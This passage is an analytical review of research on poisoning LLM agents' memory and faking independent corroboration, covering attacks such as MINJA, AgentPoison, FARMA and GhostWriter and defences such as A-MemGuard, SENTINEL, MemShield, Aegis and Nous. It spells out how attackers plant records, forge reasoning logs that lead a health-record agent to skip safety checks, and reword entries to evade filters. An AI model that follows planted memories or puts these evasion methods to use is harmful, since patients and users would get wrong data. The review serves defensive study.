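Similarity between texts can still be a useful clue to a shared origin. In Liu and colleagues' product test, a method comparing sentence meanings grouped every record correctly, while two filters comparing words missed every rewritten campaign. But the texts followed a very regular pattern, with the records in each campaign retelling the same three facts and the independent records describing different kinds of tests. The team therefore treats the result as a basic check.

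Bara tested a filter that groups reports by the similarity of their explanations, varying the wording separately from the number of sources. Each case had four reports, based on either one memo or four, and Bara rewrote the explanations in similar or different vocabulary without changing the revenue estimates. Different vocabulary raised the average number of groups by 1.4, while having four memos instead of one raised it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

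Changing the filter's similarity threshold didn't solve this. At every threshold, the filter either merged at least 85% of the pairs that came from different memos but sounded alike, or separated at least 85% of the pairs that came from the same memo but sounded different. Bara calls this a deliberately artificial stress test, and ordinary reports probably wouldn't mislead the filter so badly. But the heater customer can choose the wording of all four pages.

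Varied wording can also convince a model that is cautious about copies. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), language models judged false news about invented people and could answer "Unsure". Gemini Pro accepted the false claim 11% of the time after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. Nothing in the test showed that the differently worded reports came from separate investigations.

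### What could show that reports are independent

The term "Sybil attack" comes from a 2002 paper by John Douceur about computer networks. He argued that one person can easily create many identities unless a trusted authority issues them or each one requires substantial resources. One person can also write four different pages and present them as independent, so evidence of their independence has to come from outside the text.

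Solving Douceur's problem would not completely solve this one, because four real people can repeat the same page and one person can make two separate measurements. A system that counts evidence origins needs to know both who is reporting and how they found out.

**Authenticated identity** would limit how many people the customer can pretend to be. The shop could accept reports only from buyers with an order number, which would make the shop the trusted authority and the price of a heater the costly resource. The shop would lose reports from everyone who hadn't bought a heater, and it would have to keep personal data. An order number also wouldn't show whether a buyer had tested the return period or read about it on the customer's page.

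The system has to check sources' identities before the text reaches the model. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing in the text authenticates it. An unchecked source label could therefore help the attacker.

Citation trails, which medical reviewers already use, can show that several reports lead back to one origin. According to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), reviewers following the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing health research, should link all the reports of one study and keep the useful information from each. The tool Aggregator uses article records from the PubMed database to group papers that probably describe the same registered trial.

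Web pages rarely have an equivalent of a trial register, so someone would have to build and maintain a record of where claims came from. That record would also miss any origins that authors leave out. Bara notes that if independent evidence counts for more, people gain by hiding what they copied, so a missing citation doesn't prove that a report is independent. A citation to a shared origin is informative because it lowers the weight of the author's report. Models may fail to use the record even when authors disclose their sources. In Chen and colleagues' search test, planted pages that openly cited one another persuaded models more often than pages without citations.

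Some authors, such as a journalist protecting two informants, have good reasons to keep the origins of their reports private. Bara suggests cryptographic proofs that would show that two reports share no recorded origin without revealing the origins, but leaves the design to future work. Such a proof would cover only origins the authors had declared.

**Separate measurements** are the strongest evidence because each comes from checking the fact directly. To confirm the return period, the assistant could query the shop's till system, or a member of staff could process a test return. Each check takes time and money, so this method suits a refund policy better than thousands of minor details in a document collection.

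Even separate measurements can share an error. Bara's examples are two datasets drawn from the same population and two sensors affected by the same environmental noise. The shop's till system and policy page might both contain a figure that the same employee mistyped. Several AI agents that share a model, document collection or tools may add much less independent information than the same number of separate measurements.

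The shop doesn't need to count origins to check its own return period, because it sets the policy and can look it up. Counting matters for claims that no single source can settle, such as whether a heater overheats. It matters most when a system requires corroboration before it acts, because an attacker who can fake one additional origin may be able to trigger the action.

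## Trust scores for an agent's stored experience: the health-record experiments

When an agent saves records of its own work, every entry appears to come from the agent. A record of how it answered a question may not show whether the key step came from a customer, a web page or an attacker, so evidence is even harder to trace to its origin than on the open web.

Much of the research on this problem uses agents for electronic health records. Such an agent receives a clinician's question, writes code to query the hospital's database, and returns the result. It stores the question with its reasoning and code, and later retrieves similar entries as examples. If a planted entry leads it to look up the wrong patient, a doctor could prescribe based on another patient's history.

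### Planting records by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs no access to the memory store. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker wants the agent to fetch patient B's data when anyone later asks about patient A.

The agent has no reason to connect the two patients, so the attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a plausible reason for looking under patient B. The agent adopts this reason as the first step of its reasoning, and stores the question and the reasoning together. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the added text, until only the normal question is left. The final record contains that normal question and a false first step that the agent wrote itself.

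Repetition helps the attacker in two ways. Each round leaves another record, so planted examples can fill more of the places in the prompt. The shortened questions also resemble what a real clinician would ask, so they rank well when a clinician asks something similar.

Across three kinds of agent (for shopping, health records and general questions), the MINJA attack got malicious records into memory 98.2% of the time on average and produced the attacker's reasoning 76.8% of the time.

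An earlier attack, AgentPoison, requires much more than MINJA. The attacker must write directly to the memory, and the victim's question must contain a trigger, which is text tuned to retrieve the planted records. The tuning is fragile, and *MEMSAD* (2026) reports that the trigger never worked with Mem0, a memory system in which a language model rewrites each entry before storing it. MINJA relies more on a record's meaning than on its exact wording, so rewriting alone would probably do less to stop it.

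### What six genuine records change

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested MINJA on a health-record agent that already had some legitimate memories. The data came from MIMIC-III, a large database of hospital records. The attack tests used GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and the defence tests used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

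The attack tests used one pair of patients, one question about a stay in intensive care, and 50 versions of the misleading text. The agent retrieved the stored questions that needed the fewest single-character changes to match the new one (the smallest edit distance).

| Genuine records before the attack | Planted prompts | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
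|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six genuine records nearly stopped the attack, although only two concerned the same patient. The planted questions contained extra text about another patient, which increased their distance from an ordinary question, so the genuine questions ranked higher. Llama-3.1-8B stored at least 94% of the planted records in every test, but with three retrieved records it followed the genuine examples.

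Doubling the number of planted prompts did not clearly change the success rate, probably because they all still ranked too low to be retrieved. The team had expected an increase. Retrieving more records brought the planted ones back into the prompt, and ten places had room for all six genuine records and all four planted ones.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be much harder in a real hospital, whose system may hold millions of records. But the total matters less than the number of genuine records close to the question. A newly admitted patient may have none, and the attacker would then face the conditions in the first row of the table. The test may also understate MINJA's effectiveness, because even the shortened prompt in the team's example names the other patient. The full attack removes that text, and its last record would rank about as well as a genuine one.

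### The composite trust score

Sunil and colleagues then built a defence that gives each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1. Before the agent runs, a guard checks the question for suspicious phrases and control characters, and can use a language model to classify unclear cases. It skips high-risk questions. After the run, each further check that the result fails lowers the score, and the system stores only high-scoring entries.

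The last column below considers how each check would treat a MINJA record that swaps two patients.

| Signal | What the system checks | Effect on a record that swaps patients |
|---|---|---|
| Code safety | Whether the code runs other programs, opens files or uses the network | Passes, because the code is an ordinary database query |
| Relevance | Whether a language model thinks the code fits the question | Probably passes, because the code fetches the right kind of data |
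| Correct answer | Whether the result matches the answer in the dataset | Can fail, but a working hospital has no answer key |
| Re-execution (optional) | Whether the code works when run again in isolation | Passes, because the code works |
| Poisoning phrases | Whether the text contains known ways of redirecting one patient to another | Fails with a listed phrase, passes if the attacker rewords it |

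Combining several signals is meant to make an attacker defeat all of them at once. In this attack, however, most of the signals measure whether the agent did competent work, and an agent can do competent work while querying the wrong patient's data. None of the signals uses information about who asked the question or whether anyone else has confirmed the claim.

At retrieval, the system also lowers the trust scores of older entries. It excludes entries whose scores fall below a threshold and ranks the rest by both trust and similarity to the question. Sunil and colleagues reason that old information is more likely to be obsolete or corrupted, and they hoped that planted entries would lose influence over time.

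Suppose trust halves every 30 days and the threshold is 0.5:

effective trust = original trust × 0.5^(age in days / 30)

Time decay can favour whoever repeats a claim most recently. A planted entry with a score of 1.0 would remain usable for 30 days, and a genuine one with a score of 0.8 for only about 20. The attacker can plant a fresh copy every month, but nobody has a reason to keep restating a patient's allergy or the shop's 30-day policy, even though both stay true.

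### An empty memory and a poisoned one

Sunil and colleagues ran 101 malicious queries against the defended agent. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate entries reached the memory check, and the system rejected them all, so nothing false or useful was stored. Their scores averaged 0.28, and none was above 0.4. Only two came from queries that the team counted as malicious, so most of the others were probably genuine.

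Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 151 candidates, and the system stored 82 of them, 54 malicious and 28 genuine. All 82 had a perfect trust score of 1.0. The 69 rejected candidates scored between 0.28 and 0.40.

The team recommends calibrating the threshold more carefully, but this couldn't have helped in the second run. No score fell between 0.40 and 1.0, so any threshold in that range would have admitted the same 82 entries. No threshold can separate entries with identical scores.

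The experiments didn't really test time decay. The first run left nothing in memory to decay, and in the second, a simulated check at a threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of the 82.

One likely cause is that the same model acted as both agent and guard. A model that accepts a false explanation while answering a question may well accept it again while scoring the answer. Sunil and colleagues say that the score ended up filtering for confidence instead of security. They suggest using a database that users can't change to check any claim that a patient's record has moved.

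GPT-4o-mini did better as a judge in the *MEMSAD* tests, where it caught every planted entry, but these contained explicit commands.

### A-MemGuard: comparing what memories suggest

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, judge a memory by comparing it with related ones. A single record may look harmless alone but lead to a strange conclusion when the agent applies it to a particular question. Their system works in five steps:

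1. It retrieves several memories related to the question, four in the main tests.
2. For each memory, a model explains what that memory implies for the question and condenses the explanation into a chain of linked facts.
3. A judge model summarises the line of reasoning that most of the chains share, and marks each chain as consistent with it or not.
4. The system withholds the memories behind inconsistent chains and saves those chains as "lessons" in a separate store.
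5. The agent drafts a plan from the remaining memories. If the plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to reconsider it.

Suppose the shop's assistant has to decide whether to refund a heater bought 60 days ago. Three stored cases lead to a refusal under the 30-day policy, and a planted one leads to an approval. The judge marks the planted case as inconsistent, and its reasoning becomes a lesson for the next similar request.

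A-MemGuard deletes the passage that disagrees with the rest, while GuardRAG deletes the passages that agree most closely. Each defense works only if the attacker has planted the amount of text it was designed for.

The table shows the range of attack success rates across the models and retrievers tested.

| Test | No defence | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison on health records: planted memory retrieved | 100% | 0–2% |
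| AgentPoison on health records: attack succeeds in the end | 100% | 6–36% |
| AgentPoison on general questions: attack succeeds in the end | 28–54% | 18–43% |
| MINJA-style attack on general questions | 66–67% | 23–26% |

According to its abstract, *A-MemGuard* cuts attack success by more than 95%. In the health-record experiments, attack success at retrieval fell by that much in every configuration, but attack success in the final outcome did not fall by that much in any of them.

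With the defence, accuracy on normal health-record questions fell in three of the four configurations, by as much as 11.7 percentage points (from 83.0% to 71.3%), and rose by 1.3 points in the other. Wei and colleagues nevertheless call the harm to ordinary work minimal. The defence also increased token use to about 7,800, from 3,600 without it.

The judge model was essential. When the team replaced it with a measure of how far each chain's vector was from the average, the attack still succeeded in 72 to 100% of cases, depending on the threshold. The lessons mainly helped ordinary accuracy. In one configuration, removing them lowered accuracy from 64% to 38% but raised attack success only from 36% to 41%.

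When A-MemGuard retrieved eight memories instead of two, final attack success fell from 42% to 4%. In Sunil and colleagues' undefended agent, retrieving more memories increased attack success. A larger sample helps a majority check if the additional memories are mostly genuine, but an agent without such a check has more chances to follow a planted memory.

The method also requires memories that contain or imply some reasoning. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that it doesn't apply to memories of plain facts, because these contain no chains of reasoning to compare. An entry such as "returns accepted within 90 days" would be a borderline case, since A-MemGuard could still work out what it implies for a refund.

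### When the related memories are planted too

Wei and colleagues assume that most memories are genuine. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, built an attack called FARMA to violate this assumption. FARMA forges records of the agent's reasoning instead of facts about the world.

The attacker needs a way to write to memory, such as a compromised plugin, a shared store or inside access. In the health-record test, the attacker plants three forged log entries showing that patient data from a certain source has already passed its safety checks, then ten more that use the growing number of earlier entries as precedent. All thirteen are labeled as the agent's own verified work. The agent later skips the checks without being told to, because its memory makes them appear unnecessary.

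FARMA succeeded in all 50 trials on the health-record agent with each of three models, and A-MemGuard made no difference. A-MemGuard lowered FARMA's success rate only from 52% to 46% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% on a shopping agent. Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the difference between agents to competing evidence. The question-answering agent could see two retrieved passages and the shopping agent three product listings, but nothing in the health-record agent's prompt contradicted the forged history.

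However, the 100% rate comes from an extreme case. The trials compared an empty memory with one that FARMA had filled, so the forged entries seem to have had no genuine records to outnumber. This is similar to PoisonedRAG, where five planted passages filled all five places. The result confirms that a planted consensus defeats A-MemGuard, but it doesn't show how many forged entries an attacker would need against, say, six genuine ones.

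A planted majority could also corrupt the store of lessons, though neither team tested this. If three of the shop's four related cases were false, the genuine refusal would be the inconsistent one. A-MemGuard would withhold it and save its reasoning as a mistake to avoid, and that lesson would remain even if the false cases were later deleted.

Karamchandani and colleagues propose their own defence, SENTINEL, whose main component scores each candidate entry for signs of forgery:

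F = 0.2 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)

Each s is a number from 0 to 1, and SENTINEL rejects entries with F above 0.5, so at least three signals must respond. They are:

- internal-looking reasoning from an external source (s₁)
- a claimed number of past runs that is higher than the number of matching entries in memory (s₂)
- many stock phrases about established practice (s₃)
- claims of perfect success over many runs (s₄)
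- openings typical of forged logs (s₅).

SENTINEL cut FARMA's success rate to 0% on health records and shopping and to 6% on question answering, and it rejected none of 326 genuine entries. But the researchers had derived the list of stock phrases from FARMA's templates. When they paraphrased the forged entries to avoid the patterns, the scoring gave no significant protection.

The second signal comes closest to checking corroboration, but it counts entries rather than the sources their evidence came from. If memory already holds ten forged entries, a new entry that cites ten past runs passes this check.

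### Signs of coordination

An attacker who has to write many entries can leave traces outside the text. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das, also at ICML 2026) looks for these traces in the metadata of entries that the agent retrieves together. Its detector checks whether the same writers produced the entries, whether they arrived in a burst, and whether the agent wrote them in the same context. It flags clearly coordinated groups without calling a language model, passes clean ones, and sends borderline groups to a judge model.

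When judging entries one at a time, a judge based on Mistral-7B detected no attacks, and one based on Llama-3.1-70B flagged only 31% of planted entries. The metadata check detected at least 93% in both cases. Across 12 attacks and 48 combinations of model, retriever and dataset, the full system raised the median detection rate from 30% to 100% and made 67.8% fewer calls to the judge.

Deshmukh and Das also limit false alarms. They calibrate the judge on N clean examples, and the expected rate of false alarms is then at most

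α + 1/(N + 1)

where α is a rate that the operator chooses. Their limit is about 0.082, the value that α = 0.05 and N = 30 would give. The guarantee needs future clean groups to resemble the calibration examples. An honest burst could break this condition, for example if a nurse enters a patient's whole history in one shift or twenty customers ask about the same recall.

MemShield uses evidence from outside the text, such as who wrote an entry and when. Four reworded heater pages, for example, would still share a writer and a time. But a single planted entry shows no coordination, and an attacker could spread several entries across weeks and accounts. An attacker who can falsify labels, as the one in FARMA can, might also falsify the writer's name.

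*MemSentry* (2026) points out that MemShield acts only when the agent retrieves entries, after the planted text is already in memory. *MemSentry* instead proposes checking each entry before the agent saves it. This stops some attacks earlier, but a check on individual entries can't detect the attack that *MemPoison* (2026) describes, in which fragments each look plausible and do harm only when the agent retrieves them together.

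### Hundreds of copies or one email

Torres and colleagues question how much some repetition attacks matter in practice. An earlier attack, Zombie Agents, uses malicious web pages to get an agent to remember an attacker's instructions. According to Torres and colleagues, it works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent.

The objection holds for identical entries, which any memory system should remove. It applies less well to the attacks on health-record agents. MINJA's questions get shorter each time and FARMA's later entries each cite a different number of runs, so a filter for exact copies would keep them all. Deduplication can also remove the copies without removing their effect, because a system may merge a repeated claim into an existing entry and raise that entry's confidence, as BeliefMem's update rule would.

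Torres and colleagues' own attack, GhostWriter, needs only one email or calendar invitation. In one scenario, the attacker claims in a message that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. The team tested 16 scenarios on five memory systems and four models, after each agent had processed a simulated working week. The agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it later changed their behaviour about 60% of the time.

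The team also tried a scored admission policy, in which a language model rates each candidate memory from 0 to 1 on four fields:

usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The system stores a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The type value is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact. The origin value is 1 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email.

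Suppose an untrusted email tells the shop's assistant to approve all returns. Its vulnerability is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the system rejects it. If the email only states that the return period is 90 days, its type score is 0, so its vulnerability is also 0, whoever sent it. With the maximum score for future use and zero for reliability, its usefulness is 0.6, and the system stores it. The false email address would also pass, with a vulnerability of 0.08. This helps explain why, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the policy still admitted at least 70% of planted memories that were worded as descriptions or polite requests.

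A stricter version uses seven checks, including whether an entry contradicts other memories, plus a second judge that looks for signs that the entry has manipulated the first judge. It admitted 15% on average with three of the models but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a check at retrieval reduced final attack success to below 12% for those three models and to 20% for Llama, with little loss of utility. The team acknowledges that the weights are intuitive guesses. None of the attackers knew about the defence.

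### Six classes of attack

Repeating planted content is one of several ways to get it into an agent's memory. Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks in six classes that cover all four occasions on which agents write to memory. The table shows the share of attempts that put the attacker's instruction into memory and the share that changed behaviour in a later session. The second share is the first multiplied by the rate at which stored instructions influenced later behaviour.

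| Attack class | Stored, OpenClaw | Stored, HERMES | Changed behaviour, OpenClaw | Changed behaviour, HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18% | 43% | 8% | 37% |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 68% | 76% | 9% | 70% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45% | 85% | 5% | 60% |
| False fact that looks worth keeping | 8% | 65% | 0.5% | 27% |
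| False record of a past success | 32% | 73% | 4% | 26% |
| Task that the agent turns into a procedure | not applicable | 58% | not applicable | 36% |

Repetition produced the most stored entries on HERMES, but a command tied to an ordinary "yes" from the user changed behaviour more often. The agent's design mattered more than the class of attack. Every class was more successful on HERMES, which saves more freely and loads its memory into every session. These rates come from a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, and in some domains the test gave the agent the planted text directly, labelled as untrusted external data.

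Of these, false records of past successes most resemble the health-record attacks, because the agent stores them as experience and copies the procedure they describe. Procedures carry a further risk on HERMES, which revises them as it uses them. Dash and colleagues warn that HERMES treats every step that ran without an error as validated, including a planted one. The attacker then has to plant the step only once, because the agent's repeated use makes it look reliable.

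## Weighting memories by channel: the Aegis and Nous experiments

An attacker who plants a memory chooses its wording but usually can't choose the channel it arrives through, so a memory system can give less weight to entries from distrusted channels. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this in Aegis, an open-source memory system made by the author's company. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested it in Nous, which stores each fact as a set of probabilities. In both systems, distrusting a channel enough to weaken the attack also suppressed true information that arrived through it.

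### Three false memories per question

Aegis gives each memory a trust level based on its channel. What the user types is "internal", for example, while web pages, tool outputs and messages from other agents are "untrusted". A program that writes to memory can lower its own level but not raise it.

Karunanidhi used LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answer to each question in a long chat history, which here had about 250 exchanges. Aegis retrieved 15 exchanges per question, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from them. For each of 120 questions, another model wrote three short exchanges that gave a false answer and reused the question's wording. In one case, the false answer was that the user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the true number was 20. These false exchanges contained no instructions, and the model wrote them in a single pass without testing them against the retriever.

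These 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the collection. Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300, so the memory retained 35% of its utility.

The 1.2% figure understates the attacker's presence in the prompt. All three false memories were among the 15 retrieved for every question, and one of them always ranked first. The genuine evidence was usually retrieved too, and in a later variant of the test with nearly the same accuracy, it reached the prompt for about 99% of questions. The model usually had the right answer available and still failed to give it. Karunanidhi didn't test the effect of using only one false memory per question, so the results don't show how much repetition contributed.

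### Why screening missed all 360

Aegis checks new memories in up to four stages. It validates their format, looks for sensitive data such as passwords, applies rules for known kinds of injected commands, and sometimes uses a language model to classify the text. It refused none of the 360 false memories.

The same checks worked well against commands hidden in tool outputs. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the classifier, they caught 83% of these commands and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. The paper's abstract pairs the 83% with a 1.5% false alarm rate, but that rate comes from the version without the classifier, which caught only 62%. All of that version's catches came from the stage that looks for passwords and keys, because the commands happened to contain strings that resembled them.

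These checks can't detect a false statement that contains no instruction. A screener that reads only the sentence "You have 15 playlists on Spotify" must give the same verdict whether the user has 15 or 20, so it can't reject the sentence when it is false without also rejecting it when it is true. A better classifier can't solve this without information from outside the text, and if the screener already had the correct number, it wouldn't need the memory.

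Comparing new entries with old ones would supply some outside information. According to Quantify Labs' own product page, *Aegis Memory*, Aegis can link contradictory memories so that someone can resolve the conflict. However, the link doesn't show which memory is false, and if the false one arrived first, the true one will look like the planted one.

The count of refusals also needs some caution. Under the default settings Quantify Labs listed in May 2026, Aegis only flagged suspected injections, so it would have stored a suspicious memory anyway. Those settings also left the language-model classifier off. But Karunanidhi says the false memories were not even flagged, and other researchers have found the same weakness in other screeners.

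*The Misattribution Gap* (2026) tested four safety classifiers on 70 planted entries worded like policies. AprielGuard, the only one trained specifically on memory poisoning, let every entry through at every stage, and so did Granite Guardian. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an injection classifier scored reworded instructions at 0.96 or higher but four of five plain false beliefs below 0.1.

### How far trust can outbid similarity

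Since screening lets plain falsehoods through, Aegis has to rely on ranking. It scores each memory with a weighted sum:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + other terms

Similarity is the cosine similarity between the memory and the question. Trust is 0 for an untrusted memory, 0.5 for an unknown channel, 0.7 for an internal one, and up to 1 for the system itself. The other terms include the memory's age and how useful it has been.

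If the other terms are equal, an untrusted memory outranks an internal one when its advantage in similarity is worth more than the 0.7 gap in trust:

w_s × advantage > w_t × 0.7

Dividing by w_s gives the largest advantage that trust can overcome:

margin = w_t × 0.7 / w_s

Aegis's default weights were w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, which give a margin of 0.175. The false memories were 0.32 more similar to the questions than the genuine evidence was, so the default weights couldn't keep them from outranking it. Karunanidhi then changed w_t to 0.35 and w_s to 0.45, which raised the margin to 0.544.

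The table applies both settings to the heater, using invented similarities that differ by the measured 0.32. It leaves out the other terms.

| Memory | Similarity | Trust | Score, shipped weights | Score, corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's policy, 30 days | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| False page, 90 days | 0.82 | 0 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| Trusted note about delivery times | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.345 | 0.425 |

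The corrected weights rank the policy first, but they also rank an irrelevant note above the false page. They would rank a true web page just as low.

These are the measured results for the 120 questions:

| Setting | Accuracy | Utility retained | False memories' share of the prompt | False memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.850 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no trust weighting | 0.300 | 35% | 20.0% | 100% |
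| Attack, shipped weights | 0.317 | 37% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, corrected weights | 0.475 | 56% | 8.8% | 2% |

The small gain from the shipped weights could easily be chance (p = 0.80). The weights moved the false memories out of first place on 13% of questions, but all three still reached the prompt every time. Ranking the genuine memory higher achieves little when the prompt has room for both. Aegis removes a false memory only if at least 15 other memories outrank it. Even the corrected weights left an average of 1.3 false memories in each prompt.

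### When the true evidence is untrusted

In this first experiment, every untrusted memory was false, so an untrusted label was enough to identify a memory as false. Karunanidhi removed this advantage by labelling another 18.7% of the collection untrusted, all harmless chat that wasn't needed to answer the questions. The corrected weights still helped, raising accuracy under attack from 0.317 to 0.700.

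Karunanidhi treats 0.700 as an upper bound, because excluding all untrusted memories also removed distractions. Removing distractions may not fully explain why the result was so much better than the 0.475 in the first test, because the unattacked memory contained the same distractions and scored 0.850.

The next test had no attack. Karunanidhi labelled the genuine evidence untrusted and left the rest of each history labelled internal. Without trust weighting, accuracy was 0.858. With the corrected weights, it was 0.0417 (5 correct answers out of 120), because none of the evidence reached the prompt for any question. The model's answer was some form of "I don't know" 96.2% of the time. That is safer than approving a false refund, but the memory had become almost useless.

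With a margin of 0.544, any trusted memory whose similarity is above 0.456 outranks every untrusted one, since cosine similarity can't exceed 1. For this reason, Karunanidhi calls the corrected weight a hard exclusion filter. It excluded all the honest evidence, but in the first test some false memories still got through, probably because their wording closely matched the question's.

Karunanidhi argues that no trust weight can solve this. The experiments tried only two weights, but a simpler argument supports the conclusion. Two memories from the same channel get the same trust term, so if the other terms are equal, the one more similar to the question ranks higher. A false memory worded like the question will therefore usually outrank a true one from that channel, and any weight that keeps the false memory out of the prompt will then keep the true one out too.

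How much this matters depends on how often the only evidence comes through an untrusted channel. Karunanidhi estimates that a system that receives 10% of its evidence only through such channels would fail to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. The true share in deployed systems is unknown. In the shop example, a manufacturer's email about a heater recall might come through the same channel as the customer's false page, and the assistant would then forget both.

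### A cap on untrusted places

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the trust weight with a cap on how many places in the prompt untrusted memories can fill. For example, Aegis might allow them three of 15 places. False memories couldn't take a fourth, however well the attacker imitated the question. The three places would also be reserved, so trusted memories couldn't push out all the untrusted evidence. Karunanidhi hasn't built or tested this.

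The existing results suggest the cap would be hard to choose. A cap of three wouldn't have changed the first attack, because the false memories took three of the 15 places. A cap of one would have removed two of them. But accuracy was only 0.475 when an average of 1.3 false memories remained, so even one might lower accuracy considerably. That average is only a rough guide, because it may mix prompts with three false memories and prompts with none.

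Similarity would still decide which untrusted memories get the reserved places. Three false memories that imitate the question could fill all three places and keep out the manufacturer's email. A cap would protect trusted evidence however many false memories the attacker plants, but not honest evidence that arrives through the same channel as those memories. It would also fail if the attacker could get a false memory labelled as trusted.

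### How Nous updates a belief

Nous doesn't rank separate records of the same fact. It keeps a list of possible values for each fact, with probabilities that add up to 1, and each new report changes all of them. Suppose a report has reliability r and the fact has n possible values. Nous multiplies the old probability of each value v by a likelihood L and rescales the results:

new p(v) = L(v) × p(v) / (sum of L × p over all values)

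L = r for the reported value, and (1 − r)/(n − 1) for every other value

Data fusion uses this rule for independent sources, with r as the source's accuracy. If the odds between 30 and 90 days start even, one report of 30 days with r = 0.9 makes them 9 to 1 in favor of 30.

This arithmetic helps only if r distinguishes good reports from bad ones. When Singh gave every report the same reliability in an artificial test with conflicting reports, Nous predicted the true value 67.1% of the time, compared with 73.5% for a rule that kept the latest value. When the reliabilities matched the sources' real trustworthiness, Nous scored 100%. Singh also replaced the update with the latest-value rule on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ordinary conversations. This did not reduce accuracy, because those conversations contain few unreliable contradictions.

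Singh first had a language model estimate reliability from the wording of each report. Confidently worded lies scored 0.96 on average, so the final version also uses the channel:

r = min(provenance, content)

Provenance is a score assigned to the channel, and content is a score for the wording. A web page from a channel rated 0.2 gets at most 0.2, however confident it sounds. Hesitant wording can lower the score of a trusted user's message.

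### Fifty false reports against four true ones

Singh tested this rule in a simulation. Four trusted reports established a true value, and then an attacker sent up to 50 reports of a false one through a channel rated 0.2. The table gives the attack success rate over 400 trials per case.

| How the memory chooses a value | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest report | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
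| Most frequent value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Nous, reliability from wording alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nous, min(provenance, content) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh gave the false reports the same trust as the true ones, the attack succeeded every time. The probability formula provided no protection without the low channel score.

The third row may make wording look even worse than it is. With two possible values, one report at 0.96 can outweigh four others only if those four each score below about 0.69, so the trusted reports probably had low wording scores in that comparison.

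Singh reports that the defence holds at any volume if the channel's score, r, is 0.5 or less, and fails above about 0.55. The following derivation of these limits is not in the paper. If the value can only be 30 or 90 days, a report of 90 days multiplies the odds that 90 is correct by r/(1 − r).

| Channel score r | Effect of one report on the odds of 90 days | Effect of 50 reports |
|---|---|---|
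| 0.20 | × 0.25 | divides them by more than 10³⁰ |
| 0.50 | × 1 | no change |
| 0.55 | × 1.22 | × 22,800 |

At a trust score of 0.5, a report is as likely to be wrong as right, so it adds nothing. Below 0.5, each false report makes the false value less likely, so many of them strengthen belief in the true value. Above 0.5, each false report helps the attacker by making the false value more likely.

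The gap between 0.5 and 0.55 comes from the limited size of the flood. If each of the four trusted reports has a reliability of 0.9, they set the odds at 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, in favour of 30 days. Fifty false reports at 0.55 are enough to overturn those odds. At 0.51 the attacker would need 220, which would take longer but is still possible.

The threshold falls as the number of possible values, n, rises. As in data fusion, a report makes its own value more likely whenever the source does better than a random guess, which here means r > 1/n. If the memory lists six possible return periods, the threshold is about 0.17, so a channel rated 0.2 is no longer safe. Each false report from it multiplies the odds of 90 days against 30 days by 1.25. If the six values start out equally likely, 69 false reports would outweigh four trusted ones rated 0.9.

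Nous adds any new value it receives to the list, so an attacker could create the extra return periods by reporting them. Singh's limit of 0.5 therefore applies to facts with two possible values. A system with longer lists would need a lower limit for its distrusted channels.

### True reports on a distrusted channel

Under the same formula, correct reports from a low-rated channel can make the assistant less confident in the correct answer. With two possible values and a channel rated 0.2, each web page that correctly gives 30 days divides the odds in favor of 30 days by four. Seven such pages would reduce the lead of 6,561 to 1 to about 0.4 to 1, and the assistant would answer 90 days. An attacker who knew the rule could therefore cause a wrong answer by planting pages that give the correct one.

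Singh didn't test this attack. It follows from treating a low trust score as evidence that a channel is usually wrong, when the system may only lack reasons to trust it. One possible repair is to raise any score below 1/n to 1/n, so that reports from that channel change nothing. A flood from that channel would still fail, and honest reports would no longer have the opposite effect, though they still couldn't correct a mistake.

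Singh found that when a source with true corrections used a channel rated 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. The size of the drop depended on the kind of conflict. Accuracy was 88% where conflicting reports were sparse, but 21% where there were many unreliable ones.

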